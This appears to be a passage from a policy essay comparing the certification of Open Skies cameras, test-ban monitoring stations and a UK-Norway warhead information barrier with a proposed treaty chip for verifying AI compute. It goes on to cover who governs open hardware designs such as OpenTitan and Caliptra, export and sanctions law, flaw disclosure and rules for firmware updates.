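The aircraft then flies over a calibration target in clear daylight. For a camera, the target consists of groups of black and white bars, with narrower bars in each successive group. The experts may visit the target beforehand to check its dimensions. Afterwards both sides study the picture to find the narrowest bar they can make out. The width of that bar is the camera's resolution.

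Because a camera sees more detail from lower down, the certificate has to state a minimum height. For a digital camera, one pixel covers a strip of ground of width

$$r = \frac{p\,h}{f}$$

where $p$ is the width of the pixel on the camera's chip, $h$ is the height of the aircraft and $f$ is the focal length of the lens. Germany's newest Open Skies aircraft has pixels 4.6 micrometres wide and lenses of up to 90 millimetres. Setting $r$ to 30 centimetres gives a height of 5,870 metres, exactly the height Spitzer reports for its high-altitude cameras. The test flight is still necessary because vibration or a poor lens can make the real picture worse than the formula predicts.

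Finally, the owner and the visiting experts write a joint report. The aircraft is certified unless they can't agree on the report's contents, in which case it may not fly treaty missions until they agree. States that did not attend may not reject the conclusions.

Only one aircraft of each type has to be certified, so the observed state needs to know that the aircraft that arrives matches the certified one. Annex F gives the observed state's inspectors up to eight hours before each mission to examine the aircraft with X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and logic analysers, which record the signals inside electronics. They can also demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target. Covers that open only from outside the aircraft block the cameras on the way in and out of the country. The inspectors are on board during the mission and monitor the altitude, since flying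 at half the certified height would double the image resolution.

No equipment may transmit the pictures from the aircraft in flight. Both sides watch the film being sealed, and the overflown state has a right to a copy. A hidden high-resolution mode would therefore be of little use, because the sharper pictures would be hard to smuggle out. Unlike chip inspectors, the camera's inspectors don't have to prove that the device contains nothing extra.

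The treaty also lets the observed state insist on supplying its own certified aircraft. The observing state can then inspect the aircraft's sensors before the flight and operate them during it.

### The move to digital cameras

Digital cameras complicated the procedure, because files are easier to alter than film and software processes the image. Members had to write new rules, and in 2005 they revived the responsible working group, which had not functioned for over seven years. According to OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), the group invited seven camera manufacturers to explain their products, and an American member arranged test flights whose images went to every delegation. Members tried out procedures in workshops before adopting them. The report praises a Russian general, Alexander Peresypkin, and an American scientist, Jeff Nicoll.

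The group completed its rules for digital cameras in 2010. By then Kodak had stopped making two of its three types of film for Open Skies, so the members could not simply have kept using film.

Certification under the new rules takes five steps. The owner conducts its own test flights, submits documentation on the sensors and the processing software, demonstrates the procedure to other members, meets them to settle remaining questions, and then holds the formal certification. After each mission, experts from both sides watch as software converts the raw data into an agreed format and copies the result. They check the copies, erase the raw data, and confirm that it has been erased.

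Documentation doesn't prove that the computer runs the documented software. But both sides receive the same Open Skies images of places that at least one of them knows well, so a crude forgery would be risky. Spitzer writes that satellite companies acknowledge that their pictures can't match the authenticity of Open Skies images, because only one party processes a satellite picture.

### The dispute over the Tu-214ON

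Russia presented the first digital camera system for certification, the OSDCAM 4060, in 2013. A small Moscow company had built it from forty small cameras with consumer chips and lenses. The United States took eight months to sign the certificate. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that suspected the camera could gather more than it should. They lost the argument to officials who pointed out that the 30-centimetre resolution limit is the same for digital cameras as for film. TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported in June 2014 that the United States had signed the certificate for the camera's use on the An-30B, an older propeller aircraft.

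Russia then installed the same camera system on a new long-range jet, the Tu-214ON. The War Zone's *Russia's New Surveillance Jet To Make First U.S. Visit* describes years of American complaints about the plan, including concerns that the aircraft might carry infrared cameras and radar. In September 2018, more than 70 experts from 23 states spent ten days on the certification, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018).

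On the last day, 11 September, every delegation except the American one signed. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the United States gave no explanation, though members had already approved the camera on two other Russian aircraft. A senior Russian defence official called the refusal a breach of the treaty. A week later, Andrea Thompson, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts". She did not say what the consultation covered or why it had not taken place earlier.

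The United States told the other members on 19 September that it would certify the aircraft, and signed on 24 September. A State Department official told Defense News that an extensive inspection had shown that the aircraft and its sensor met every requirement (*US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft*, 2018). None of these accounts mentions any change to the aircraft between the refusal and the signature, so the delay seems to have come from Washington rather than from a problem with the aircraft.

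The rules made such a delay easy. Annex D sets no deadline for resolving a disagreement about the report and doesn't require the objector to give reasons, though in 2006 the members added some procedures for resolving conflicts during certification. By contrast, a state that prohibits an individual flight must explain why in writing to all members within seven days. A chip agreement could apply that stricter rule to certification. Security agencies might still refuse to put their real reasons in writing, since an objection to a particular circuit could reveal how they attack such circuits.

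The new aircraft could not be used for treaty flights at first. None took place in 2018, because Georgia would not accept Russian flights over its territory and the dispute blocked every other country's flights too. The larger dispute was over Russia's limits on flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed Baltic territory. The United States gave those limits as its reason for leaving the treaty, which it did on 22 November 2020, according to DW's *US officially withdraws from Open Skies treaty* (2020). Russia denied violating the treaty, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020) notes.

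Russia stayed for another year. It demanded that the remaining members promise not to pass data from flights over Russia to the United States, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) gives 18 December 2021 as the date Russia left. The disputes that led members to leave were about where aircraft could fly and who could see the pictures. The cameras were working as certified, and Germany had just spent around 120 million euros on a new aircraft to carry them.

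### Certifying a test-ban station

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. To detect them, it provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, describes the network as it stood at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
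|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shaking of the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shaking of the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

Host countries own and operate the stations, but the organisation's technical secretariat specifies what each station must do. A primary seismic station, for example, has to measure ground motion at least 40 times a second and deliver usable data at least 98% of the time. Engineers first survey the site to measure its natural noise. The host and the secretariat, usually with contractors, then build the station, install the equipment and test it. The secretariat certifies the station once it meets all the technical and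 operational requirements.

If a renovation or new equipment significantly affects a certified station's data, the secretariat checks the station again, which it calls revalidation. It revalidated ten stations in 2025, as well as a system in Brazil that detects radioactive gases.

An infrasound station in China was certified in 2025. By the end of that year, 307 of the network's 337 facilities had certificates, including 14 of the laboratories. Progress has become slow, as the network had already reached 300 certified facilities in 2019. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* describes the remaining facilities as the hardest, both logistically and politically. In April 2026, CTBTO reported in a headline that an infrasound station in Antarctica was bringing the United States close to completing its share.

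The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them had not ratified it as of late 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. They include the United States and China, which signed but never ratified, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. All three still host certified monitoring stations. Rival states might likewise begin certifying AI verification equipment long before they could ratify a treaty that relied on it. But without a treaty in force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection when the data look suspicious.

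### Signing data at the sensor

A state that wanted to hide a nuclear test would have a reason to falsify data from stations on its own territory. To make this harder, each station signs its data close to the sensor. In a seismic station, a digitiser turns the motion of the ground into numbers, and an authentication device next to it signs each packet of several seconds of data before the packet goes to Vienna over a satellite or other link.

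The private key stays in the authentication device. The secretariat runs the authority that certifies the matching public keys, so both it and the member states can check the signatures themselves. Altering a packet in transit invalidates its signature. Each packet also includes the time, taken from navigation satellites, so recipients can detect old recordings resent as new.

Signatures can't show whether someone has interfered with the instrument, so the stations also have tamper sensors. If somebody opens the vault or the equipment housing, or moves an instrument, the next packets contain a warning. The warning is part of the signed data, so removing it later would invalidate the signature.

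A government with good laboratories might still extract the key or bypass the tamper sensors, since the station is on its land and its own staff run it. It would then have to forge a convincing seismic record. About four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur worldwide on an average day, and anyone can calculate when their waves should reach a station. A station that sent a false recording of quiet ground would soon miss an earthquake that neighbouring stations had recorded. To avoid this, the government would have to remove the explosion's signal while leaving every natural signal intact.

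Even a perfect forgery at one station might not hide a nuclear test, because stations in other countries can also detect the waves. The network has no stations in North Korea, but CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* notes that it detected all six of the country's declared nuclear tests.

The Prover's fear that a signed report might contain hidden data had already come up in the United States in the late 1970s. American planners were considering sensors that would show the Soviet Union how many American silos held missiles, but not which ones. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the proposed method of authenticating the sensors' messages left room for hidden bits. With 1,000 silos, ten bits would be enough to identify one, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Simmons later showed that widely used signature schemes have the same problem. It matters far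 more for a chip that handles an unreleased AI model than for earthquake recordings, which member states share anyway.

### The UK-Norway information barrier

The joint project most like a treaty chip produced a much simpler device. In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could verify that another country was dismantling a warhead. The inspectors would want to confirm that a closed container held weapon material. But the gamma rays from a warhead reveal details of its design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build nuclear weapons.

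The partners developed an information barrier, a device that makes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed. A germanium detector measures the energy of each gamma ray. Simple electronics count the rays at each energy, compare the counts with criteria that both sides have agreed, and turn on a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon material. Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays at 1,173 and 1,333 kiloelectronvolts, so the device had to find peaks at both energies. The teams also swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors. A later version tested for weapons-grade plutonium.

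Designing the device together gave both teams a full understanding of what each part was for. It also showed them that the two sides needed different assurances. The host has to know that the device can't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to know that its light shows the correct result. A measure that reassures one side can worry the other. For instance, a cable for reading out diagnostic data would help the inspectors check the device but could also leak the host's secrets.

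Custody proved as difficult as design. Both sides want to be the last to examine the device before it measures a warhead, because whoever has it last can alter it. Afterwards, the host will not want to let it leave, since its memory might contain secrets. One remedy is to build a batch of identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. Like sampling finished chips, this can miss a single bad device.

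The partners showed that two countries could design such a device together, but they did not fully solve the problem of proving that the physical device in use matched the design. They were also allies, so neither had to expect the determined sabotage that China and the United States might expect from each other.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton described an information barrier built around a very old processor to make the electronics easier to trust. They used the 6502, the chip in the Apple II home computer of the 1970s. It has only about 4,000 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed and mapped all of them. A 6502 made in the 1970s is unlikely to contain a trojan designed to subvert warhead inspections, because nobody making it could have known it would be used for them. The chip would run modern signature schemes very slowly, though perhaps fast enough for hourly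 reports.

### Testing the analogy

The table compares these instruments with a security chip for AI hardware.

| | Open Skies camera | Test-ban station | UK-Norway device | Treaty chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | High, with commercial chips inside | High, with commercial chips inside | Low | Millions of transistors |
| Check on its output | Calibration targets and known places | Earthquakes and other stations | Known radioactive sources | Test jobs and power meters, for some claims |
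| Secrecy of what it measures | Low, since both sides get the pictures | Low, since members share the data | Very high | Very high |
| Number of units | Tens of aircraft | 321 stations | A few | Possibly millions |
| Changes after certification | New certification | Revalidation for major changes | Another joint review | Frequent firmware updates |

Members accepted the OSDCAM 4060, even though it contained forty cameras' worth of consumer electronics, because they could measure its performance and control where its pictures went. The certification rules did not require anyone to photograph the circuits in its image chips. A chip design could similarly fix the exact length, format and timing of every report, and use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. That would address the Prover's fear of spying reasonably well. It wouldn't help the Verifier, who needs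 the reports to be true and would still depend on inspecting the silicon, for example by comparing samples with the layout.

The chip's output is also much harder to check. The nearest equivalent of a calibration target is for the Verifier to ask the Prover to run a job of known size, then see whether the chip reports the right number of operations. But a chip could report correctly only during tests, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions. A bar target on an airfield is a safer test, because if a camera sharpened its pictures only outside tests, both sides would see that those pictures were suspiciously sharp. If a chip under-reported only the Prover's secret jobs, nobody would have a second record of those jobs to compare with its reports.

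Power meters and cable taps can partly fill the gap, serving the same purpose as neighbouring seismic stations but much less effectively. They could expose a large secret training run but probably not a single altered chip that leaked a model's key. An AI computation also produces no waves that a station in another country could record.

The chip most resembles the UK-Norway device because both must keep the underlying data secret. When both sides may see the raw data, as with aerial pictures or seismic records, they can argue about a suspicious result and study it further. A red light from an information barrier gives inspectors very little to study. If a chip reported a violation that the Prover denied, the Prover might have to reveal the secret workload to disprove the report. The states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, for example by re-running the workload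 on computers that both sides guard.

Chips would also be far more numerous than the equipment certified under existing treaties. At about a hundred Open Skies flights a year, a full eight-hour inspection before each one would take 800 hours. Inspecting a million chips as thoroughly would take eight million hours, or a year's work for about 4,400 inspectors. The test-ban organisation has certified an average of about 11 stations a year since issuing its first certificates in 2000. Certifying every chip separately is therefore impractical. The states could certify the design and the production line, as Open Skies members certify a type of aircraft, but they would have to replace the inspection of every unit with random samples and quick automatic tests. Certifying gateways on a data centre's cables would be easier, because each site might need only a few dozen devices.

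The old certification procedures are least suited to firmware updates. An Open Skies member that wants to change a sensor must give 90 days' notice and have the replacement certified. When Russia submitted data on a digital camera for its Tu-154 aircraft, the certification period was at least 120 days, according to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*. That delay is acceptable for a camera, but a chip may need new firmware sooner if someone publishes an attack on it. The Caliptra project disclosed two serious flaws within about two months in the summer of 2026, and a 120-day review of a fix would leave machines exposed to a known attack for four months. If new firmware appeared every three months, each version would be out of date before its review had finished.

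Rushing the review would be dangerous too, because an urgent security fix is a good place to hide a backdoor. The states could keep the slow procedure for new silicon and create a faster one for firmware. With reproducible builds, each side would need to review only the changed lines, and competent teams might finish a small fix in days. Until then, the Verifier could treat reports from the affected chips as less reliable and send more inspectors, much as Open Skies rules allow a demonstration flight when someone doubts a certified sensor.

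## Who controls an open design when its contributors' governments are rivals

Someone must have the authority to approve firmware updates for a treaty chip. For OpenTitan and Caliptra, that authority now belongs to a few companies, most of them American. A Chinese ministry can download either design, but no Chinese organisation can vote on what goes into the next version.

### Who decides today

lowRISC owns OpenTitan's name and, ultimately, its code repositories. Under OpenTitan's *Technical Charter*, lowRISC's board of directors must approve any change to the charter or to the project's goals. A project director appointed by that board can approve or reject major technical proposals alone. The charter still describes a steering committee that decides unanimously, so parts of it may be older than current practice.

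The project now has a four-seat governing board, whose members OpenTitan lists as lowRISC, Google, Nuvoton and the German security company Giesecke & Devrient. At least 60% of the members must vote, and 75% of those voting must agree. With four members, a proposal always needs three votes, so any two members can block it. If one member is absent, each of the others has a veto.

A technical committee decides most design questions by the same percentages. Two of its five current members are from lowRISC, two are from Nuvoton and one is from Google. The committee also appoints the committers, the engineers who can merge changes into the official code. Each change must first pass automated tests and human review, according to OpenTitan's *Project Governance*. Outsiders may suggest changes, but lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026)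 says most contributions come from members and academia. lowRISC wants to keep out code that contributors had no right to give away.

Gold members, the highest-paying tier, can see security flaws before anyone has fixed them if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to OpenTitan, lowRISC can change this and other benefits at its sole discretion. This early access may matter more for a treaty than the votes do, because a government that learned of an unfixed flaw through one of its companies could use it to forge reports.

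Caliptra's four founders, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, make up its technical committee. Major technical decisions need three quarters of the vote, or three of the four companies. Under Caliptra's charter (CHIPS Alliance, 2023), anyone who signs a licensing agreement can propose code, but only committee members can merge it. Other organisations in CHIPS Alliance can nominate engineers to the committee, which decides whether to accept them.

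Chinese organisations do have seats one level higher. CHIPS Alliance's *Governance* lists nine directors, including one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software and one from VeriSilicon, a Shanghai-listed chip design company. The directors can veto changes to Caliptra's charter but do not approve its code. Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, is an ordinary member. An older version of CHIPS Alliance's *Members* shows Alibaba in the top tier, but the 2026 list does not include it.

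Anyone can manufacture a chip from OpenTitan's public code, but calling it an OpenTitan chip requires approval from the directors of lowRISC, a British company. A treaty would need its own approval process, since Beijing is unlikely to let lowRISC decide which chips qualify, or to accept a Taiwanese company's vote on the design.

### What American export law covers

American export rules control chips, software and technical knowledge, but generally don't cover technology published without restrictions. An American engineer can put RTL (the code that describes a chip's logic) on a public website even though Huawei may download it. Huawei has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it controlled American items. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the first Trump administration's approach as mostly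 "actor-based", meaning it singled out particular companies.

The exemption covers little beyond published material. A finished chip, an unpublished layout or private engineering advice may require a licence. Since October 2022, American citizens have also needed one to help factories in China make advanced chips, even if no American technology is involved. A treaty chip made on an old node should fall outside that rule, but a new guarantee processor might not.

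The easiest way to cooperate legally is therefore to work in public, and Caliptra's charter already requires its committee to hold technical discussions where anyone can follow them. Security flaws are the exception, because engineers need to discuss them privately until they have a fix. The *Security Incident Handling Process* of Trusted Firmware, an open project that writes security firmware mainly for Arm processors, warns that export controls may prevent some of its projects from distributing a fix privately. Those projects can then give affected companies extra time to write their own.

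Writing separate fixes would be a poor solution for a shared chip, because the two states would end up with two versions of the firmware to review. A treaty would need a standing American licence that let engineers from both sides exchange unpublished fixes.

The Commerce Department could try to narrow the publication exemption, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. A ban on publishing RTL would probably face a similar challenge. The government could more easily restrict Americans' work with particular foreigners, as some members of Congress proposed for RISC-V.

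### RISC-V and the limits of a Swiss address

The processors in both OpenTitan and Caliptra use the RISC-V instruction set. The foundation that maintains RISC-V was originally American. It announced in 2019 that it would move to Switzerland and completed the move in 2020. It moved because some foreign members feared that American trade restrictions might disrupt its work, though no restriction had yet done so.

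The foundation's American members remained subject to US law after it moved. In October 2023, The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground* reported that Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, wanted any American person or company to obtain an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V. This requirement would have applied wherever the foundation was registered. Gallagher and other lawmakers argued that China was exploiting open collaboration to catch up in chips and modernise its army.

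Members of the committee wrote to the Commerce Secretary the following month, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET noted that the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 covered architectures only in narrow circumstances. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks of RISC-V, but it does not appear to have introduced a general licence requirement for such work. Libnanews' *RISC-V* (November 2026) reported that RISC-V was gaining ground despite American restrictions, though its users still depend on the rest of the chip industry.

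Political pressure could still produce new limits. In the same month, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus in Congress on restricting chip exports to China after a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The debate is about chip sales, not published designs, but Nvidia has one of Caliptra's four votes and may be reluctant to propose joint work with Chinese engineers while it continues.

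A Swiss body could usefully hold a treaty chip's official code and keep its register of approved versions, but it could not guarantee that American or Chinese engineers would be allowed to keep contributing. For that, each government would have to exempt the work in its own law.

### The Russian Linux maintainers

In October 2024, the senior Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen Russians from the list of people who maintain parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. He cited "various compliance requirements". Another developer later passed on the lawyers' advice that people working for companies under American sanctions could not remain on the list. The Russians' code stayed in the kernel, and they could still download and modify Linux, but they lost their official role in deciding what went into the parts they had maintained.

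American sanctions generally exempt published information, but the Treasury reads the exemption more narrowly for works that a sanctioned person is still helping to create. A sanctioned engineer may therefore be allowed to read the code but not to develop it with Americans.

The case is relevant to Caliptra because CHIPS Alliance is a fund of the Linux Foundation, which is American. If the Treasury imposed full sanctions on VeriSilicon, the foundation's lawyers would presumably give similar advice. So far, most large Chinese technology companies face export controls or investment bans instead. Huawei, for example, is on the Entity List but not under the Treasury's full blocking sanctions.

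A treaty could name the two governments' engineering teams as permanent participants and exempt them from later sanctions. If one state thought a particular engineer was a spy, it could ask the other to replace that person, but it could not remove the whole team. Without such a rule, the United States could end China's part in maintaining the chip while formally remaining in the treaty.

### China's own open designs

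China has open projects that do not depend on American maintainers. The best known is XiangShan, a fast RISC-V processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The United States added the institute to the Entity List in December 2022, but XiangShan's code is public, so Americans can still read it. Its licence, Mulan PSL v2, is in Chinese and English, and the Chinese text prevails if the two versions differ. Alibaba has also published several of its XuanTie processor designs.

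These are general-purpose processors, and turning one into a root of trust would require adding protected key storage, a noise source and defences against physical attack. But they show that China has engineers who could take over the digital part of a shared design if the partnership ended. American reviewers could examine a Chinese open core just as Chinese reviewers can examine Ibex, so a joint project could use parts from both countries.

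### Who hears about a flaw first

Current laws would give some governments a head start in learning about flaws.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies and some open-source organisations to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Act takes full effect in December 2027. lowRISC counts as an open-source steward, which has lighter duties than a manufacturer. Under OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*, lowRISC must warn the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours, provide an initial assessment within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The 24 hours begin only when lowRISC is reasonably certain that somebody is exploiting the flaw. lowRISC says that manufacturers who use its designs must also tell it about any flaws they find and share their fixes.

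China's rules are broader and more secretive. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies including the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The United States has no equivalent general duty for companies, but its agencies can keep flaws they discover secret for intelligence use.

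A Chinese company that finds a flaw in the shared chip may have to tell its own government within two days but be forbidden to tell the US government. An American company that finds one may need an export licence before it can explain the details privately to the Chinese government. A treaty would have to override both restrictions, perhaps by making a joint office the chip's legal supplier and giving that office a US export licence.

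The office could run a shared system for reporting flaws. A researcher's computer would encrypt each report with a random key, then encrypt that key separately for each government. Both governments would receive the same file at the same moment, and a log copied to both capitals would record when it arrived. Companies that must warn their own government could do so through the system. This would keep one government from privately using ordinary researchers' reports to develop attacks, but an intelligence agency could still hide a flaw it had found itself.

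### A reference copy and rules for changing it

Each state needs its own complete copy of the approved design on computers it controls. Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts the OpenTitan and Caliptra repositories. In 2019, GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Each state's copy should include the RTL, firmware, compilers, tests, layout and written reasons for each decision. The states could compare hashes of their two copies to confirm that they are identical.

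OpenTitan's contributors grant a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence, so they can't later withdraw the code from a state that holds a copy, though a company that sues over patents in the design can lose its patent licence. The copyright licence doesn't cover the closed parts of a chip. If a foundry or the supplier of a memory block could cancel its licence, a state might have all the RTL and still be unable to manufacture the chip. The states would therefore need permanent licences for those parts before production began.

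Next come the rules for changing the approved copy. If $n$ votes exist and a change needs $k$ of them, a participant can block it alone only with at least

$$n-k+1$$

votes. (Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at $n-k$, which is one vote too few.) Caliptra has four votes and requires three, so it takes two companies to block a change. The United States and China would both insist on being able to block one alone, which explains Aarne and Petrie's rule that every approver must sign each update. The chip would check the signatures against public keys installed when it was assembled.

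Adding approvers makes it harder for one group to abuse the rules but slows repairs. If each approver has an independent 90% chance of signing a sound fix within a week, the chance that all of them sign in time is 81% with two approvers and 35% with ten. Smaller countries could share one signature through a bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

Because flexHEG firmware could expire, an approver could refuse to sign a new version until its rivals made concessions, and wait for their chips to lock. Aarne and Petrie would let fewer approvers extend the old version's life than are needed to approve a new one. With only two approvers, if an extension needs both signatures, either state can still threaten a shutdown. If it needs one, a state could agree to strict new firmware in public and secretly extend the old version in some of its own data centres.

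One proposed remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Another is to have every chip attest to its firmware version and block any return to an older one. A state could still secretly run the old version on some chips and claim they had been lost in transit. If a treaty needs only reports, the states can avoid much of the problem by letting expired chips keep computing but having the Verifier reject their reports.

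### One urgent patch

Suppose the shared chip can install firmware without restarting, and a mistake in that function lets the machine's owner run unapproved firmware while the chip attests to the approved version. Caliptra disclosed a somewhat similar mistake in June 2026. If a researcher in Shenzhen reports the flaw and both governments receive the details the same day, each will know how to forge reports from its own data centres.

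By Wednesday, engineers from both countries have written a short fix. Each side compiles it and gets the same file. The United States signs on Thursday, but China's reviewers ask for two more weeks because the fix also changes a function that handles keys. They might have found a real problem, or their government might want time to exploit the flaw, and Washington can't tell which. Two weeks isn't unusually slow by current standards, since OpenTitan requires at least that much notice for any technical committee vote held by email.

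The states could have agreed in advance on one of several rules.

| Rule | Result in this dispute | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Both must sign every change | The flaw stays open for two more weeks | Delay a fix while exploiting the flaw |
| Either can issue a temporary fix | Machines get the fix on Thursday | Present a backdoor as an urgent repair |
| Either can switch off an optional function, but both must sign new code | Updates without a restart stop on Monday | Switch off functions to disrupt the rival's data centres |

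The third rule seems best for this flaw. Engineers would build a separate switch for each optional function, and both states would review each switch before any chip shipped. Either state could then sign a command to turn that function off for 30 days, but it would need the other's signature to repeat it. The chips would go on signing reports, and operators would have to restart machines to update them. This is a nuisance but much safer than letting one government add code to its rival's computers.

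Switching off the flawed part would not help if it were essential, such as the signature circuit or the random number generator. The reports would stop altogether, which might be what a cheating Prover wanted. The states would have to rely on inspectors and other evidence until they agreed on a fix, and a flaw in the boot ROM might require new chips.

The fix also does nothing until the Prover installs it. CHIPS Alliance explains that developers raise the security version number of Caliptra's replaceable firmware after a critical repair. A Verifier could read that number in each attestation and reject reports from chips still running the old version after, say, a week.

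### Leaving the treaty and forking the design

If the dispute never ended, either state could fork the design, meaning it would develop its own copy separately. The licences of OpenTitan and Caliptra allow this. Because partners who are ignored may fork the design and leave, the current maintainers have a reason to treat them fairly. Each state also knows that it would keep years of engineering work if the other left.

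A state can keep the design by forking it, but that doesn't give it control of chips already in use. If those chips accept only firmware that both states have signed, neither state can patch them after the other withdraws. Giving each state a master key for this situation would also give it a way to cheat before any withdrawal. The states could instead approve a final firmware version in advance, to be activated when a withdrawal takes effect.

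If a treaty relies only on reports, this final version could erase the treaty's signing keys and leave the AI hardware running normally. No government would then have to fear that a rival could cripple its data centres by leaving the treaty. The choice is harder if the treaty enforces rules on the hardware, because removing all restrictions would reward the state that left. Aarne and Petrie suggest falling back to a permanent set of basic rules that always allows small computations, though they expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

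The withdrawal period could last six months, during which both states would still have to disclose flaws and sign fixes. They could use the time to replace the chips or set up other monitoring. Some risk would remain, because each state would know the old chip in as much detail as the other and would perhaps have thousands of samples to practise attacking.

Forking the design while the treaty is in force would split the standard. If American and Chinese engineers each replaced a different, randomly chosen 5% of the original code every year, about 60% of that code would remain in both versions after five years. Each side would have to review the other's changes as well as its own, and a fix for one version might not work in the other. A flaw in the remaining common code could still compromise both. Makers of AI hardware might also have to support two modules, and other countries would have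 to decide which one to trust.

A separate version does less harm if the states agree on exactly what a report must contain, how to check its signatures and which tests every chip has to pass. The circuits behind that common interface could then differ, and a Verifier could still read reports from either version. A fork would be unsuitable for a machine with two national chips that must match, because those chips need independently written code.
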